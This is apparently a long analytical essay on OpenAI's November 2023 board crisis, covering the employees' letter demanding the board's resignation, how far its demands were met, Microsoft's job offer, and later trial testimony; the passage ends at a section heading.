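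The remark is much harder to defend as a judgement about OpenAI in November 2023. The company's collapse would not have stopped its work, because much of the staff would probably have continued it at Microsoft or other companies, where OpenAI's nonprofit would have had no authority. The nonprofit would have lost its influence and most of its money, with no clear benefit to humanity. Sutskever said that "at that point in time, the answer was definitely 'No' for me."

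Toner may have spoken before anyone knew of Microsoft's offer. She told the Journal that the directors had "all worked very hard" to keep the company succeeding. She was probably defending a correct principle to people who wanted to know how the board would save their jobs. It was a bad answer for that audience and gave the letter its most damaging line, but it does not show that she misunderstood her duty.

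### The directors' competence

The strongest testimony that the board was incompetent comes from one of its own members. Sutskever said in his deposition that the process before the dismissal "was rushed" because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". At the trial, according to Wired, he added that his colleagues had accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good". He had an interest in blaming others, but he was also criticising a decision he had initiated and voted for. He testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, so a lack of time to think about it can't explain the haste.

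Nadella was harsher and called the dismissal "amateur city" on the witness stand. He had sided with Altman throughout, and Microsoft was a defendant, so his opinion counts for less than Sutskever's. Shear's counts for more than Nadella's because the directors had chosen him. In a post on Monday 20 November, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, Shear wrote that the "process and communications around Sam's removal" had gone "very badly" and promised to hire an independent investigator. He also said that the board had not acted over any "specific disagreement on safety".

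The directors had not prepared for the reaction. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that the staff's readiness to leave and the extent of management's support for Altman surprised the directors. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". This was a serious misjudgement, given that employees owned shares and the chief executive was famous. It was also avoidable, because a few conversations with senior staff before the decision might have warned the directors.

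The directors have a better case for having acted at all. Toner testified by video that there was "no one single cause" but "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to oversight, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). McCauley described "repeated crisis events" caused by Altman's behaviour and a "toxic culture" in which others copied his dishonesty. Toner said in a 2024 podcast that all four directors had concluded they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). When she left the board, she also denied that the directors wanted to slow down OpenAI's work, according to *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced after the Sam Altman incident* (Robison, 2023).

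Toner's deposition, which Heath excerpts, gives examples of the pattern. At a dinner, D'Angelo heard questions about OpenAI's startup fund, which invested in other companies, and he asked about its structure. The directors then learned that Altman owned the fund, although he was supposed to sit on the board with no financial interest in OpenAI. In April 2023 Altman proposed that D'Angelo leave the board over a conflict of interest. Toner thought the conflict did not meet the standard the directors had agreed on, and she concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had become more active. Altman also wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to Will Hurd's election campaign while expecting Hurd to return to the board, but he dropped the idea when the three independent directors objected. Hurd is one of the two people the signatories later suggested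 as directors.

Altman rejects the overall account of his conduct. He told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." An OpenAI spokesperson said in 2023 that the account of his conversations about Toner's seat differed significantly from his recollection. The court did not resolve these disputes about what was said in private. But the directors did not invent their concerns after the event. Murati confirmed several of them under oath, when she had good reason to play them down.

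If the directors' account is broadly right, they were entitled to dismiss Altman. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify on nonprofit governance, told the jury that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is among a nonprofit board's most important responsibilities. He said a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission, and should not accept incomplete or unreliable information from one. He was testifying on assumed facts, so his testimony supports the directors' authority but is little help in judging whether they used it well.

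The signatories and the directors both thought that oversight of OpenAI had broken down, but they blamed different people. The signatories wrote that the directors were incapable of overseeing the company. The day before, the directors had written that Altman's behaviour had undermined their ability to supervise it. Toner testified that she "was used to the board not being ... informed about things", as quoted by the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper.

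### Whether the conclusion follows

The letter's claim about written evidence is accurate if it refers to what the directors disclosed. The quotation about the mission is genuine, but it is better evidence that the directors were tactless than that they were incompetent. The directors did replace Murati as interim CEO, but whether this hurt the company depends on one's existing view of Altman. The letter's charge of bad faith remains unproven.

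These findings are enough to conclude that the directors handled the dismissal badly, and Sutskever's testimony would be enough even without the letter. But the signatories also claimed that the directors could not oversee the company at all. That follows only if people who mishandle one dismissal are unfit to supervise anything, which is too strong a premise. The same directors had noticed problems with Altman's candour that his chief technology officer later confirmed, and noticing such problems is a large part of oversight.

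The letter's conclusion that the board couldn't oversee OpenAI is more convincing as a practical claim. By Monday, 20 November, the directors had lost the support of the executives and most of the staff, and could no longer expect anyone to carry out their decisions. A board in that position can't oversee a company, even if it was right about the chief executive. The signatories were correct about this, though partly because signing the letter had itself weakened the board.

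## The three demands and how far they were met

The signatories demanded that the directors resign and that the board appoint two new directors and reinstate Altman and Brockman. Two days later, OpenAI had agreed on a new board and Altman was set to return, so the staff had clearly won some of what they wanted. The demands were loosely worded, and a strict reader and a generous one would judge quite differently how far they were met.

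### "All current board members"

The first demand was that "all current board members" resign. That meant all four, including Sutskever, so he signed a demand for his own resignation. The Irish Times, carrying a Financial Times report, wrote that the staff wanted "the three directors holding out" to resign. That fairly described who was resisting by Monday night, but the staff had called for all four to resign. The newspaper added that Sutskever had signed without saying he would leave the board.

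The order of the demands is a bigger problem. The signatories listed the resignations first, then the appointments, which they wanted "the board" to make. Read literally, the first demand would have made the other two impossible to carry out, because there would have been no board left once all four directors had resigned. The investors could not have appointed new directors themselves, since they had no vote over the nonprofit.

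Presumably nobody meant that the four directors should resign before appointing their successors. The demand would work if they voted their successors onto the board and then left, or signed resignations that took effect once the successors were in place. The executives' earlier proposal, as the signatories described it, also puts resignation before appointment.

Still, the order matters because it determines who controls the succession. Directors who must appoint their successors before leaving can reject any candidate they distrust and stay until they find one they like. This is roughly what happened over the weekend. On Sunday, Chang and colleagues reported that the directors had agreed in principle to step down but had so far refused to do so officially, and that they were vetting candidates. If that is right, the staff were demanding on Monday something the board had already conceded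 in principle. The board and staff had yet to settle who would take over, and the signatories offered only two suggestions.

The demand for reinstatement is also ambiguous about which board it means. The four directors could have reversed their own decision before resigning, or left the matter to the new directors, who would have been formally free to decide against Altman. The signatories would hardly have accepted that risk, so in practice the demands only made sense as a package that both sides agreed in advance.

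### Two lead independent directors

A lead independent director heads the other independent directors. Companies usually create the role when the chair of the board is also an executive, since an executive can't easily lead a discussion of the executives' performance. Companies normally need only one, but the signatories asked for two, who would have had no other independent directors to lead if they were the only ones on the board. The drafters most likely used the term loosely, to mean two outsiders with enough standing to take charge. They may also have expected a larger board with more independent directors, but they didn't specify its size.

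On the reading most favourable to Altman and Brockman, the letter required at least two new independent directors and the return of both men to their old board seats. That would have made a board of four, half of them executives of the company they were supposed to supervise. A majority would have been three, so the independent directors could not have dismissed Altman without his own vote or Brockman's. The three independent directors on the old board had also needed one insider's vote, but Sutskever had provided it. Aschenbrenner's objection that the signatories had not called for an independent board is therefore serious, even though they had asked for independent directors.

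The signatories asked for two directors "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", so the two men were examples, and any two suitable outsiders would have met the demand. Engadget quoted the same words, so "such as" is not an error in one copy. Wired's *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* said that the letter requested the appointment of Taylor and Hurd, which would mean the board failed to meet the demand if it left out either man.

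### Reinstating Altman and Brockman

"Reinstates" is the vaguest word in the demands, because the signatories did not say which posts they wanted Altman and Brockman to have back. The board had removed Altman from both his job and his board seat. It had removed Brockman only from the board, and he had resigned as president himself.

The demand to reinstate Altman and Brockman can be read in at least three ways. The signatories might have wanted the board to reverse the dismissal as the letter describes it, which would give Altman his job back and Brockman his board seat. This reading fits the text best, but it oddly gives Brockman a stronger claim to a seat than Altman. They might instead have wanted only the executive jobs restored, which fits their threat to go and work for the two men at Microsoft, since that had nothing to do with board seats. Or they might have wanted both men to regain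 their jobs and their board seats.

Neowin summarised the demand as bringing Altman and Brockman "back into the company", and many signatories probably understood it that way. Someone choosing between jobs at OpenAI and Microsoft would care who ran the company day to day. The directors would have cared much more about the board seats, because the board could dismiss the chief executive and Altman would again have had a vote on the board.

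### Who Taylor and Hurd were

Taylor was a programmer and entrepreneur who had been president and chief operating officer of the software company Salesforce. He was then its co-chief executive with Marc Benioff from November 2021 to January 2023, according to Tech.co's *New OpenAI Board Confirmed by Sam Altman with One Big Surprise*. He had also been through a public boardroom fight as a Twitter director in 2022, when Musk offered $44 billion for the company and then tried to pull out. Fortune (2025) reports that the board sued and forced Musk to complete the purchase.

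Hurd, a Texas Republican, had served three terms in the US House of Representatives. He had a degree in computer science and had co-written bipartisan legislation on a national strategy for AI. When he joined the board in May 2021, OpenAI (2021) said it needed expertise in public policy as well as technology. He left in July 2023, shortly after entering the presidential race. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loses Director With Exit of Republican Hopeful Hurd* (2023) counted him as the third director to leave that year, after Hoffman and Zilis.

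Neither Taylor nor Hurd worked for OpenAI, so both would have counted as independent directors in the usual sense. Their independence from Altman is less clear. Wired mentioned Taylor's close ties to Altman, and Altman had wanted to donate to Hurd's campaign while expecting Hurd to return to the board.

By suggesting that Hurd return to the board, the signatories may have been proposing to reverse one of the changes that had made Altman's dismissal possible, though few of them can have noticed. In *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever, who signed the letter himself, agreed that he had been waiting for the right board dynamics before trying to replace Altman. He wanted a majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and he got it through "a sequence of rapid departures". He could not remember who had left, but the three departures of 2023, including Hurd's, fit the description.

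### Where the names came from

The drafters could easily have come up with both names. Several people had told Chang and colleagues on Sunday that Taylor would be on the new board, and OpenAI's longer-serving staff knew Hurd as a former director. In a message to employees that OpenAI published on 29 November, Altman thanked Hurd, Taylor, Summers and Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, who had "put their lives on hold" to help. He did not say when any of them had started or what they had done. The drafters most likely took both names from talks already under way, which would also explain why they could present them so casually.

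The names of Taylor and Hurd did not come from the list of candidates that Microsoft's executives drew up, which attracted a lot of attention at the trial. According to Wired, Nadella testified in May 2026 that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors. They vetoed at least two, and one of the 14 later joined the board. GeekWire's *'Strong, strong no'* dates their text thread to 21 November, the day after the letter. It names 13 outside candidates, and neither Taylor nor Hurd is among them. Microsoft's Kevin Scott also made a "not really serious" offer to serve.

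The thread is better evidence about the settlement than about the letter. In it, Altman asked Microsoft's executives what they thought of possible directors while he negotiated his return. Scott's "strong, strong no" was to Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella also objected to Greene, and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because both had ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, among others.

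Musk's lawyers argued that these texts showed how much influence Microsoft had over a nonprofit in which it had no formal role. According to GeekWire's report from the courtroom, Nadella answered that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had started the discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. The board did have that formal power, but Altman was very unlikely to ignore the company that had promised him a job and supplied most of OpenAI's money, and the texts show him asking for its agreement.

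By Tuesday evening Altman was proposing a board of three: Taylor, D'Angelo and Lawrence Summers, an economist and former US Treasury secretary. Altman would be chief executive but not a director. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought Summers clever "but so mercurial" and called the choice too risky. Altman replied that he would accept it, given his conversations with Summers and the state of things. He wrote, "it's bullshit but i want to save this", and asked whether the others could live with it. He may have meant Summers or the whole arrangement, but he was describing a compromise in either case. Nadella asked whether he could call Summers that night.

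Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested had a background in safety. Nadella said he did not think safety was the problem, and that OpenAI needed a board with "the right sort of maturity". His answer is at least consistent with the letter, in which the signatories asked for a board that could lead the company "forward in stability" and did not ask for qualifications in AI safety.

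### The settlement

On Monday night the directors had still not agreed to the demands. The Irish Times, citing a person with direct knowledge of the negotiations, reported that the board was prepared to test whether employees would really quit. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, told staff that the two sides would talk again in the morning, "when everyone's had a little more sleep".

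They reached a deal late on Tuesday, San Francisco time. OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle" for Altman to return as chief executive, with a "new initial board" of Taylor (chair), Summers and D'Angelo. *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (Gordon, 2023) quotes the announcement, which does not mention Brockman. Shear, whom Altman was replacing after two days in the job, wrote that he was "deeply pleased".

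The new board formally took over on 29 November. Murati became chief technology officer again, and Pachocki, Sidor and Mądry returned to the company. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever were no longer directors. Microsoft got a non-voting observer on the board, which the signatories had not asked for.

| Demand | Outcome in November 2023 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| All four directors resign | Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left; D'Angelo stayed | Mostly |
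| Two new lead independent directors | Taylor and Summers joined; Hurd did not | Yes, in substance |
| Altman reinstated | Chief executive again, but not a director | Yes for his job, no for his seat |
| Brockman reinstated | Back at work, but not a director | Yes for his job, no for his seat |

The clearest departure from the letter was that D'Angelo stayed on the board. The signatories had called all four directors incapable of overseeing OpenAI, yet he kept a seat on the new three-person board. He provided some continuity, since neither Taylor nor Summers had taken part in the old board's discussions about Altman. GeekWire still listed D'Angelo as a director in May 2026, while Summers had resigned in November 2025 after revelations about his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

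The second demand, for two new lead independent directors, was met more fully. The new directors, Taylor and Summers, were both outsiders. The letter had named Hurd only as an example, so the demand did not depend on his appointment. Neither new director had the title of lead independent director, but Taylor became chair. Because he was an outsider, the board did not need anyone else to lead the independent directors.

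The demand was met for Brockman if "reinstates" meant bringing him back to work, but not if it meant reversing what the board had done to him. He returned to the executive role he had resigned but did not regain the seat the board had taken from him. Altman wrote that the two of them were "partners in running this company" but had never worked out how to show this on the organisation chart.

### How much the letter had to do with it

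The staff got most of what they asked for, but the letter may not have been the reason. Much of Tuesday's settlement was already under discussion before the letter came out. By Sunday the directors had agreed in principle to step down, people close to the talks expected Taylor to join the new board, and the senior executives were pushing for Altman's return.

The directors ended Sunday's talks by appointing Shear, but within two days of the letter they agreed to Altman's return. The staff's threat to resign had made refusal riskier, because the board now stood to lose most of the company's employees as well as quarrel with its investors.

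The threat seems to have affected Microsoft as well. According to The American Bazaar, Nadella testified that he had been "very worried that the employees were all going to leave en masse", which would have been bad for both companies. He did not say that the letter caused his worry, and he had offered Altman a job before it appeared. But the letter must have given him more reason to get Altman back into OpenAI.

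The board also faced other pressures in those two days. Investors were exploring legal action and working for Altman's return, Nadella was publicly backing him, competitors were courting OpenAI's researchers and customers, and Shear reportedly would not stay without a written explanation. The effects of these pressures are hard to separate from the letter's. Investors, for example, had their own money to protect, but The Irish Times reported that they also "swung behind staff demands".

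Testimony from the directors would help show why the board agreed to resign and restore Altman. Musk's lawyer asked Sutskever when the board had agreed to this, and he said, "Later in the week." The lawyer then asked why, but the published transcript contains no answer.

The terms of the deal suggest that the directors could still bargain with their power to appoint the next board. If they had simply surrendered to the letter, D'Angelo would have left the board too, and Altman and Brockman might well have regained their seats. Instead, Altman stayed off the board and accepted an independent review of what had happened. Most plausibly, the letter made it very hard for the directors to keep Altman out, and the negotiations settled the conditions of his return.

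### Altman's return to the board

The November arrangement was meant to be temporary. Taylor (2023) posted that he had a "full plate of commitments" and would step away from OpenAI once the transitional tasks were done, but he was still chair in May 2026.

On 8 March 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced three new directors. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a physician, had been chancellor of the University of California, San Francisco, and head of the Gates Foundation. Nicole Seligman had been general counsel of Sony Corporation, and Fidji Simo was chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. Altman rejoined the board the same day.

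Three and a half months after the letter, the third demand had been met for Altman on every reading. Brockman did not get a seat, and he was not on GeekWire's list of directors in May 2026 either. The first demand was no closer to being met than in November, because D'Angelo remained on the board. On paper, OpenAI now had far more independent directors than the two the signatories had requested. Altman was the only one of the seven board members who worked for the company, whereas three of the six had been insiders before his dismissal.

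Desmond-Hellmann was the candidate from Microsoft's list who later joined the board. Her appointment fits the argument of Musk's lawyers about Microsoft's influence, but is weak evidence for it, because a search firm unaware of Nadella's texts could easily have suggested her. She had run a large foundation and a university and sat on Pfizer's board.

### What the WilmerHale review found

OpenAI announced the new directors together with the results of the independent review. Taylor and Summers had formed a special committee to oversee the review, and on 8 December 2023 they hired the law firm WilmerHale. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, executives and the old board's advisers, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of their findings.

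According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a "breakdown in trust" between the old board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or statements to investors, customers or business partners. WilmerHale also concluded that the board's announcement of 17 November had "accurately recounted" its decision and reasons. This means that the directors did believe Altman had not been candid with them, but it does not establish whether they were right.

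The finding about safety seems to conflict with McCauley's deposition, since several of the incidents she confirmed involved safety reviews. The two are compatible if the directors were worried about what Altman had told them about those reviews, rather than about the danger of a particular product. But this distinction is a fine one, because a director who cannot trust what the chief executive says about safety checks has a kind of safety problem even if every model turns out to be harmless.

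WilmerHale's review largely supports the staff's criticism of the procedure. It found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable and had not warned key stakeholders, conducted a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise OpenAI.

The lawyers did not adopt the letter's larger conclusion. They found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, though his conduct "did not mandate removal". The board was therefore allowed to dismiss him but not obliged to. Most of the disagreement is about whether dismissing him was a good decision, and the summary contains no finding on that.

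Taylor told reporters the review had concluded that the old board "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). That phrase is not in the published summary. It also does not refute the signatories' charge of bad faith, because Taylor was talking about the dismissal and their charge concerned the weekend's negotiations.

The special committee recommended that the full board endorse the decision of 21 November to rehire both men, and the board declared its "full confidence" in them. Taylor and Summers, however, owed their seats to the same settlement that had brought Altman back, and Altman had proposed both of them to Microsoft that Tuesday. A finding that his return had been a mistake would have called their own appointments into question. But the old directors had accepted them too, and judging by his texts, Altman does not seem to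 have been getting the board he wanted. Sutskever, who had no evident reason to flatter either man, testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence.

### The missing report

The review is harder for outsiders to judge because they cannot read a report of it, and sources disagree about whether one was ever written. In March 2024, OODA Loop wrote that the lawyers had submitted a report and that OpenAI had not published it. Two years later Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, wrote that the review had never produced a written report.

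The second version fits OpenAI's own wording better. In the summary, OpenAI said that WilmerHale had "briefed the Special Committee several times" and did not mention a written report. Law firms sometimes report orally to avoid creating a document that an opponent could obtain in a lawsuit, and OpenAI had reason to expect lawsuits. That would be an ordinary precaution, but it would leave a later board or court without a report to check the summary against. The summary, which is the main public account of the findings, is a few paragraphs released by the committee that commissioned the work.

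Altman recalled that the directors who joined in March 2024, who would be supervising him, had received oral briefings on the investigation. The New Yorker reported that a person involved disputed this.

The lawyers who conducted the investigation had interviewed Sutskever, but when OpenAI's lawyer asked him at his deposition whether he had any reason to question its integrity, he said he had been "too removed from those procedures" to judge.

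## The threat to leave for Microsoft

The signatories made their threat in the last three sentences of the letter. They wrote that they "may choose to resign from OpenAI" and join the Microsoft subsidiary. They added that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone "should we choose to join". They used firmer wording in the final sentence, writing that they "will take this step imminently, unless" the board meets their demands.

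### "May" and "will"

"May" and "will" don't contradict each other. An employee who will leave unless the board agrees to the demands can truthfully say that she may leave, because she doesn't yet know what the board will do. "Choose" is harder to reconcile with "will", because it suggests that the signatories would still have a decision to make if the board refused, while "will" suggests that they had already decided.

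The letter says that the signatories "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, then that they "will take this step imminently" unless the board meets their demands. This mix of tentative and firm wording may be an accident of hurried drafting, but it was convenient because "may choose" could reassure nervous employees while the directors still received an ultimatum.

The phrase "this step" is also less clear than it looks, because the letter used it for resigning and joining Microsoft together. An employee who resigned and went to Google would have carried out only half of the threat.

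### A resignation, a promise, an option or a warning

The letter was a conditional threat to resign, not a resignation. It made the signatories' departure depend on the board's answer and gave no leaving date, so the directors had no resignations to accept. The signatories still called OpenAI "the company we work for". Pachocki, Mądry and Sidor had resigned on Friday without setting conditions, and by Monday they were joining Microsoft, according to a post by Brockman that the Sun Journal reported.

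A promise is harder to rule out, because "will" is the usual word for making one. But a promise normally offers the other side something it wants and gives it grounds for complaint if the promise is broken, and the directors would hardly have had grounds for complaint if their employees had stayed. The signatories probably weren't promising one another to leave together either, although that would make some sense, since each had more reason to go if the rest went too. They addressed the letter to the board, wrote nothing about what they owed each other, and used the phrase "may choose", which would be strange in a pact.

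The phrases "may choose" and "should we choose to join" describe an option, and would have told the directors only that their staff had somewhere else to go. In the final sentence, the signatories also set conditions for staying.

The passage is a threat, as most journalists called it. It is conditional, gives no date and opens with a hedge. "Warning" also fits the passage as a whole, but the word is a little too mild. Unlike a doctor who warns a patient about smoking, the signatories controlled the harm they described, and they mentioned it to change the directors' minds.

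### How the press reported it

Many reporters dropped the letter's hedge about resigning. In *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*, Reuters reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that about 500 employees "said they would resign". Gizmodo's *Microsoft Hires Altman and Employees Threaten to Leave if Altman Doesn’t Return* describes a letter "stating that they would quit". InformationWeek wrote that employees "say they will follow" Altman to Microsoft. In its account of the 2026 trial, Piedmont Exedra still wrote that hundreds of employees "said they would leave".

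"Would" is a fair paraphrase as long as the condition stays attached, because the signatories did write "will". But reports often omitted or misstated the condition too. InformationWeek left it out. In the news report that AllSides reposted as *Hundreds of OpenAI employees threaten to follow Altman to Microsoft* (2023), the employees "will join" Altman's new venture unless the remaining directors resign. On that version, the directors could have kept their staff by resigning without reinstating Altman. Gizmodo wrote that the staff would quit "if Altman wasn't reinstated and the board resigned". Taken literally, this means they would quit only if the board did resign.

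Other outlets were more careful. Neowin put "may quit" in its headline, and Wired wrote that employees were "saying they may quit". The difference matters for judging what happened next, because an employee who stayed went back on her word only if she had said she would quit, not that she might.

### The condition in plain logic

"Unless" means "if not". The final sentence can be set out with four letters:

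- **R**: all the current directors resign.
- **N**: the board appoints two new lead independent directors.
- **A**: the board reinstates Altman and Brockman.
- **L**: the signatories leave for the Microsoft subsidiary.

The signatories wrote "L, unless R and N and A", which is the same as:

**If not (R and N and A), then L.**

Because "and" joins the demands, the board had to meet all of them. The sentence covers only what would happen if the board refused, and the signatories never wrote that they would stay if it agreed. Everyone inferred that they would, since the directors would otherwise have had no reason to give way.

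The settlement did not meet the letter's demand that all current board members resign, because D'Angelo kept his seat. The letter's full condition was therefore unmet, however generously one reads the other two demands. By the letter's logic, the signatories should have left for Microsoft, but they stayed.

"Imminently" is vague enough that the sentence could still have been true on Monday night, when the directors were still refusing to resign and the staff had not yet left. But D'Angelo then stayed on the board for at least two and a half years, which is too long to count as "imminently".

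A better explanation is that the settlement made the threat impossible to carry out. The signatories had threatened to join a unit "run by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman", and by Wednesday both were returning to OpenAI. An employee who insisted on leaving because D'Angelo was still on the board would have had nobody to follow to Microsoft. The condition reads like a formal rule, but the staff used it as an opening bid, asking for more than they needed and then settling for less.

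### Who promised the jobs

The signatories also stated that Microsoft "has assured us" of positions for all OpenAI employees. They did not say who at Microsoft had given the assurance, or when.

Nadella's announcement late on Sunday did not promise jobs to all OpenAI employees. In a separate post to Altman, he cited Microsoft's experience with the founders of GitHub, Mojang Studios and LinkedIn, and said he was "looking forward to having you do the same" (Fortune, 2023). That might reassure a founder, but the post did not offer ordinary engineers anything.

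The Irish Times reported that Microsoft had committed on Sunday to hire Altman, Brockman and any other OpenAI staff who chose to join them. If so, the assurance came hours before the letter. The newspaper did not name the person who made the commitment or say who received it. The commitment may never have been in writing, because Best of AI, summarising a later Business Insider investigation, wrote that Microsoft had "verbally agreed" to match employees' pay.

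In interviews on Monday, Nadella indicated that OpenAI employees were in the process of coming on board, but he did not explain what this meant (The Decoder, 2023). Microsoft's Kevin Scott made the clearest public offer a day after the letter. "We have seen your petition," he wrote on X to his "partners at OpenAI", adding that "if needed, you have a role at Microsoft that matches your compensation" (CRN, *Microsoft Prepared To Poach Hundreds Of OpenAI Employees, CTO Says*). Scott was answering the letter, so his post can't be the assurance the signatories had in mind, but it shows that Microsoft was willing to support their claim. According to a report carried by Newsio (2023), it was not immediately clear whether the offer had conditions.

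Nadella confirmed at the trial that he had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any other OpenAI employees who might leave, because employees were planning to quit en masse, according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. Scott also emailed colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman, "expressing loyalty to them, and saying they will resign", according to court exhibits reported by GeekWire. Employees were therefore talking about resigning before the letter, and Microsoft made its offer partly in response. The signatories then used the offer to strengthen their threat.

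The letter's claim was substantially true, though nobody has publicly identified who passed on Microsoft's assurance. Altman is the most likely candidate, because Nadella had sent him Microsoft's plan on Saturday evening and he was texting Murati throughout Sunday night. The letter's "us" was probably loose wording, since Microsoft could have told a few people, who told the rest. Sutskever, who signed the letter, testified that he was not initially aware of the proposal to absorb OpenAI's staff, according to Reuters.

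### Whether the subsidiary existed

Nadella had announced a "team", and Scott called it an "AI Research Lab". The signatories used the more specific term "subsidiary", meaning a separate company owned by another. Unlike a team within Microsoft, a subsidiary can employ people, hold money and issue shares in its own name. The distinction mattered to people whose wealth was mostly in OpenAI shares, because Microsoft needed a way to replace or buy those shares if they left.

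Microsoft had a subsidiary in mind. On Saturday morning, the day after the dismissal, Nadella texted Altman, "I have one idea." At 8:25 that evening he sent Altman a message from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. According to GeekWire's account of the exhibits, the new company would be called Microsoft RAI Inc., for "Responsible Artificial Intelligence", and the papers were ready to file when the Washington Secretary of State's office opened on Monday morning. Microsoft could then fund the subsidiary and take the other steps needed to get it running. Smith wrote that Microsoft was "ready to go if that's the direction we need to head", and Altman replied, "kk."

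On Saturday night, therefore, the subsidiary had a name and unfiled papers, but it did not legally exist and had no money. Smith's "if" suggests that Microsoft had not yet committed to filing them.

Some accounts of the trial go further. Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft was "already" establishing the company by the morning after Altman's dismissal. Smith's message is better evidence because he wrote it at the time, and he treated the filing as still to come. Luciano-Adams describes only paperwork that Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up by 18 November, and The American Bazaar writes that Microsoft had finished the legal work within 24 hours. Both descriptions are consistent with Microsoft being ready to form the company but not having done so yet.

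It is unclear whether Microsoft filed the papers that Monday. Even if it did, the drafters had finished the letter overnight, before the state office could have opened on Smith's schedule, so the "newly announced Microsoft subsidiary" they mentioned almost certainly did not legally exist at the time.

The drafters' word, though wrong, matches the private plan better than the public announcement. Perhaps someone who had seen Smith's message, or had heard about it from Altman, helped with the text. Or the drafters may simply have read Nadella's post to Altman and assumed that the new unit would work like GitHub and LinkedIn, which Microsoft bought and kept as distinct businesses.

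The American Bazaar reports that the Microsoft subsidiary never became a working business because Altman returned to OpenAI within days.

### What the offer would have cost

Nadella confirmed in a deposition that taking on the OpenAI staff would have cost roughly $25 billion. That is almost twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and more than $32 million for each of about 770 employees.

Accounts differ on what the money was for. GeekWire describes it as enough to match employees' pay and their unvested equity, meaning shares they would have earned only by staying at OpenAI. The text messages suggest that Microsoft would also have bought out employees' vested shares, which they already owned outright. Heath describes an exchange with Altman and Nadella in which Lightcap put the price of the staff's equity at $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares. Since adding Sutskever's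 vested shares raised the total, Lightcap was probably counting other employees' vested shares as well.

Standard pay packages could not account for the $25 billion. Best of AI puts typical pay at $300,000 or more in base salary and $2 million in equity over four years. That much equity for all 770 employees would have totaled about $1.5 billion. Most of the $25 billion must have reflected the holdings of founders and early employees, and the rise in OpenAI's value since they received their shares.

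Lightcap's role was awkward. He was still running OpenAI's operations and, according to the Sun Journal, he signed the letter telling the board to resign. He was also working out for Microsoft's chief executive what it would cost to hire OpenAI's staff away. He may have seen this as contingency planning for the employees' sake. His work shows that the offer was more than a slogan in the letter, since at least a few senior people were calculating its cost.

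In his post, Scott promised to match "compensation" but did not mention shares, which for many employees were worth far more than their salaries. An employee who signed on Monday morning had a second-hand assurance of a job at a company that did not yet exist, on unpublished terms. Some staff doubted that Microsoft would match their pay, according to Best of AI.

### What the offer did to the board

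Despite these uncertainties, the offer influenced the directors. Toner testified that Microsoft's willingness to hire everyone "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. She said, as quoted by Luciano-Adams, that it "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and gave Altman much more leverage to demand his job back. Her reasoning is sound, although she had voted to dismiss him and it may suit her to say that a large company left the board no choice. Employees who threaten to quit are harder to defy when they have another job waiting, especially one with their old boss and most of their colleagues. Fortune (2023) reached much the same conclusion at the time, writing that Nadella had "shrewdly forced the board's hand" with a "blanket job guarantee".

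Nadella described his motives differently, telling the court that he wanted to help the board "get control of their own employees". It is hard to see how offering all those employees jobs would do that. His other explanations are more convincing. He did not want Altman to start a separate company or recruiters to hire away the staff, and Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* quotes him as saying in testimony, "We wanted to hang on to the band." In his deposition he said that hiring Altman's team was "definitely not my preferred thing", and that the worst outcome would have been for them all to leave for Microsoft's competitors. So he made an offer that he hoped few people would need to accept, and it helped bring about the outcome he preferred, in which Altman returned to OpenAI and the staff stayed.

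It is uncertain whether the staff would have gone to Microsoft. Business Insider reported in December 2023 that the threat had been largely a bluff. Wccftech relays a similar statement from a former employee and complaints from others that they felt pressure to sign. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) adds that staff thought Microsoft slow and bureaucratic and feared losing money on their shares. But three researchers had already quit and were going to Microsoft, and Scott had heard of many more who were ready to resign before the letter came out. People who disliked Microsoft also had alternatives, since Marc Benioff of Salesforce publicly offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who sent him a CV. If Altman had stayed away, many of the signatories would probably have left OpenAI, but fewer would have gone to Microsoft than the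 letter implied.

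## How many people signed

By the end of Monday 20 November 2023, the day the letter became public, 747 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed it, and by Tuesday morning 749 had. The directors might have coped with losing fifty employees, but not with losing almost everyone. Press reports from those two days give totals from 490 to 749, mostly because employees were still signing while journalists were writing. The press also used two different figures for OpenAI's headcount, so percentages differed even between reports that gave the same number of signatures.

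### The count through the day

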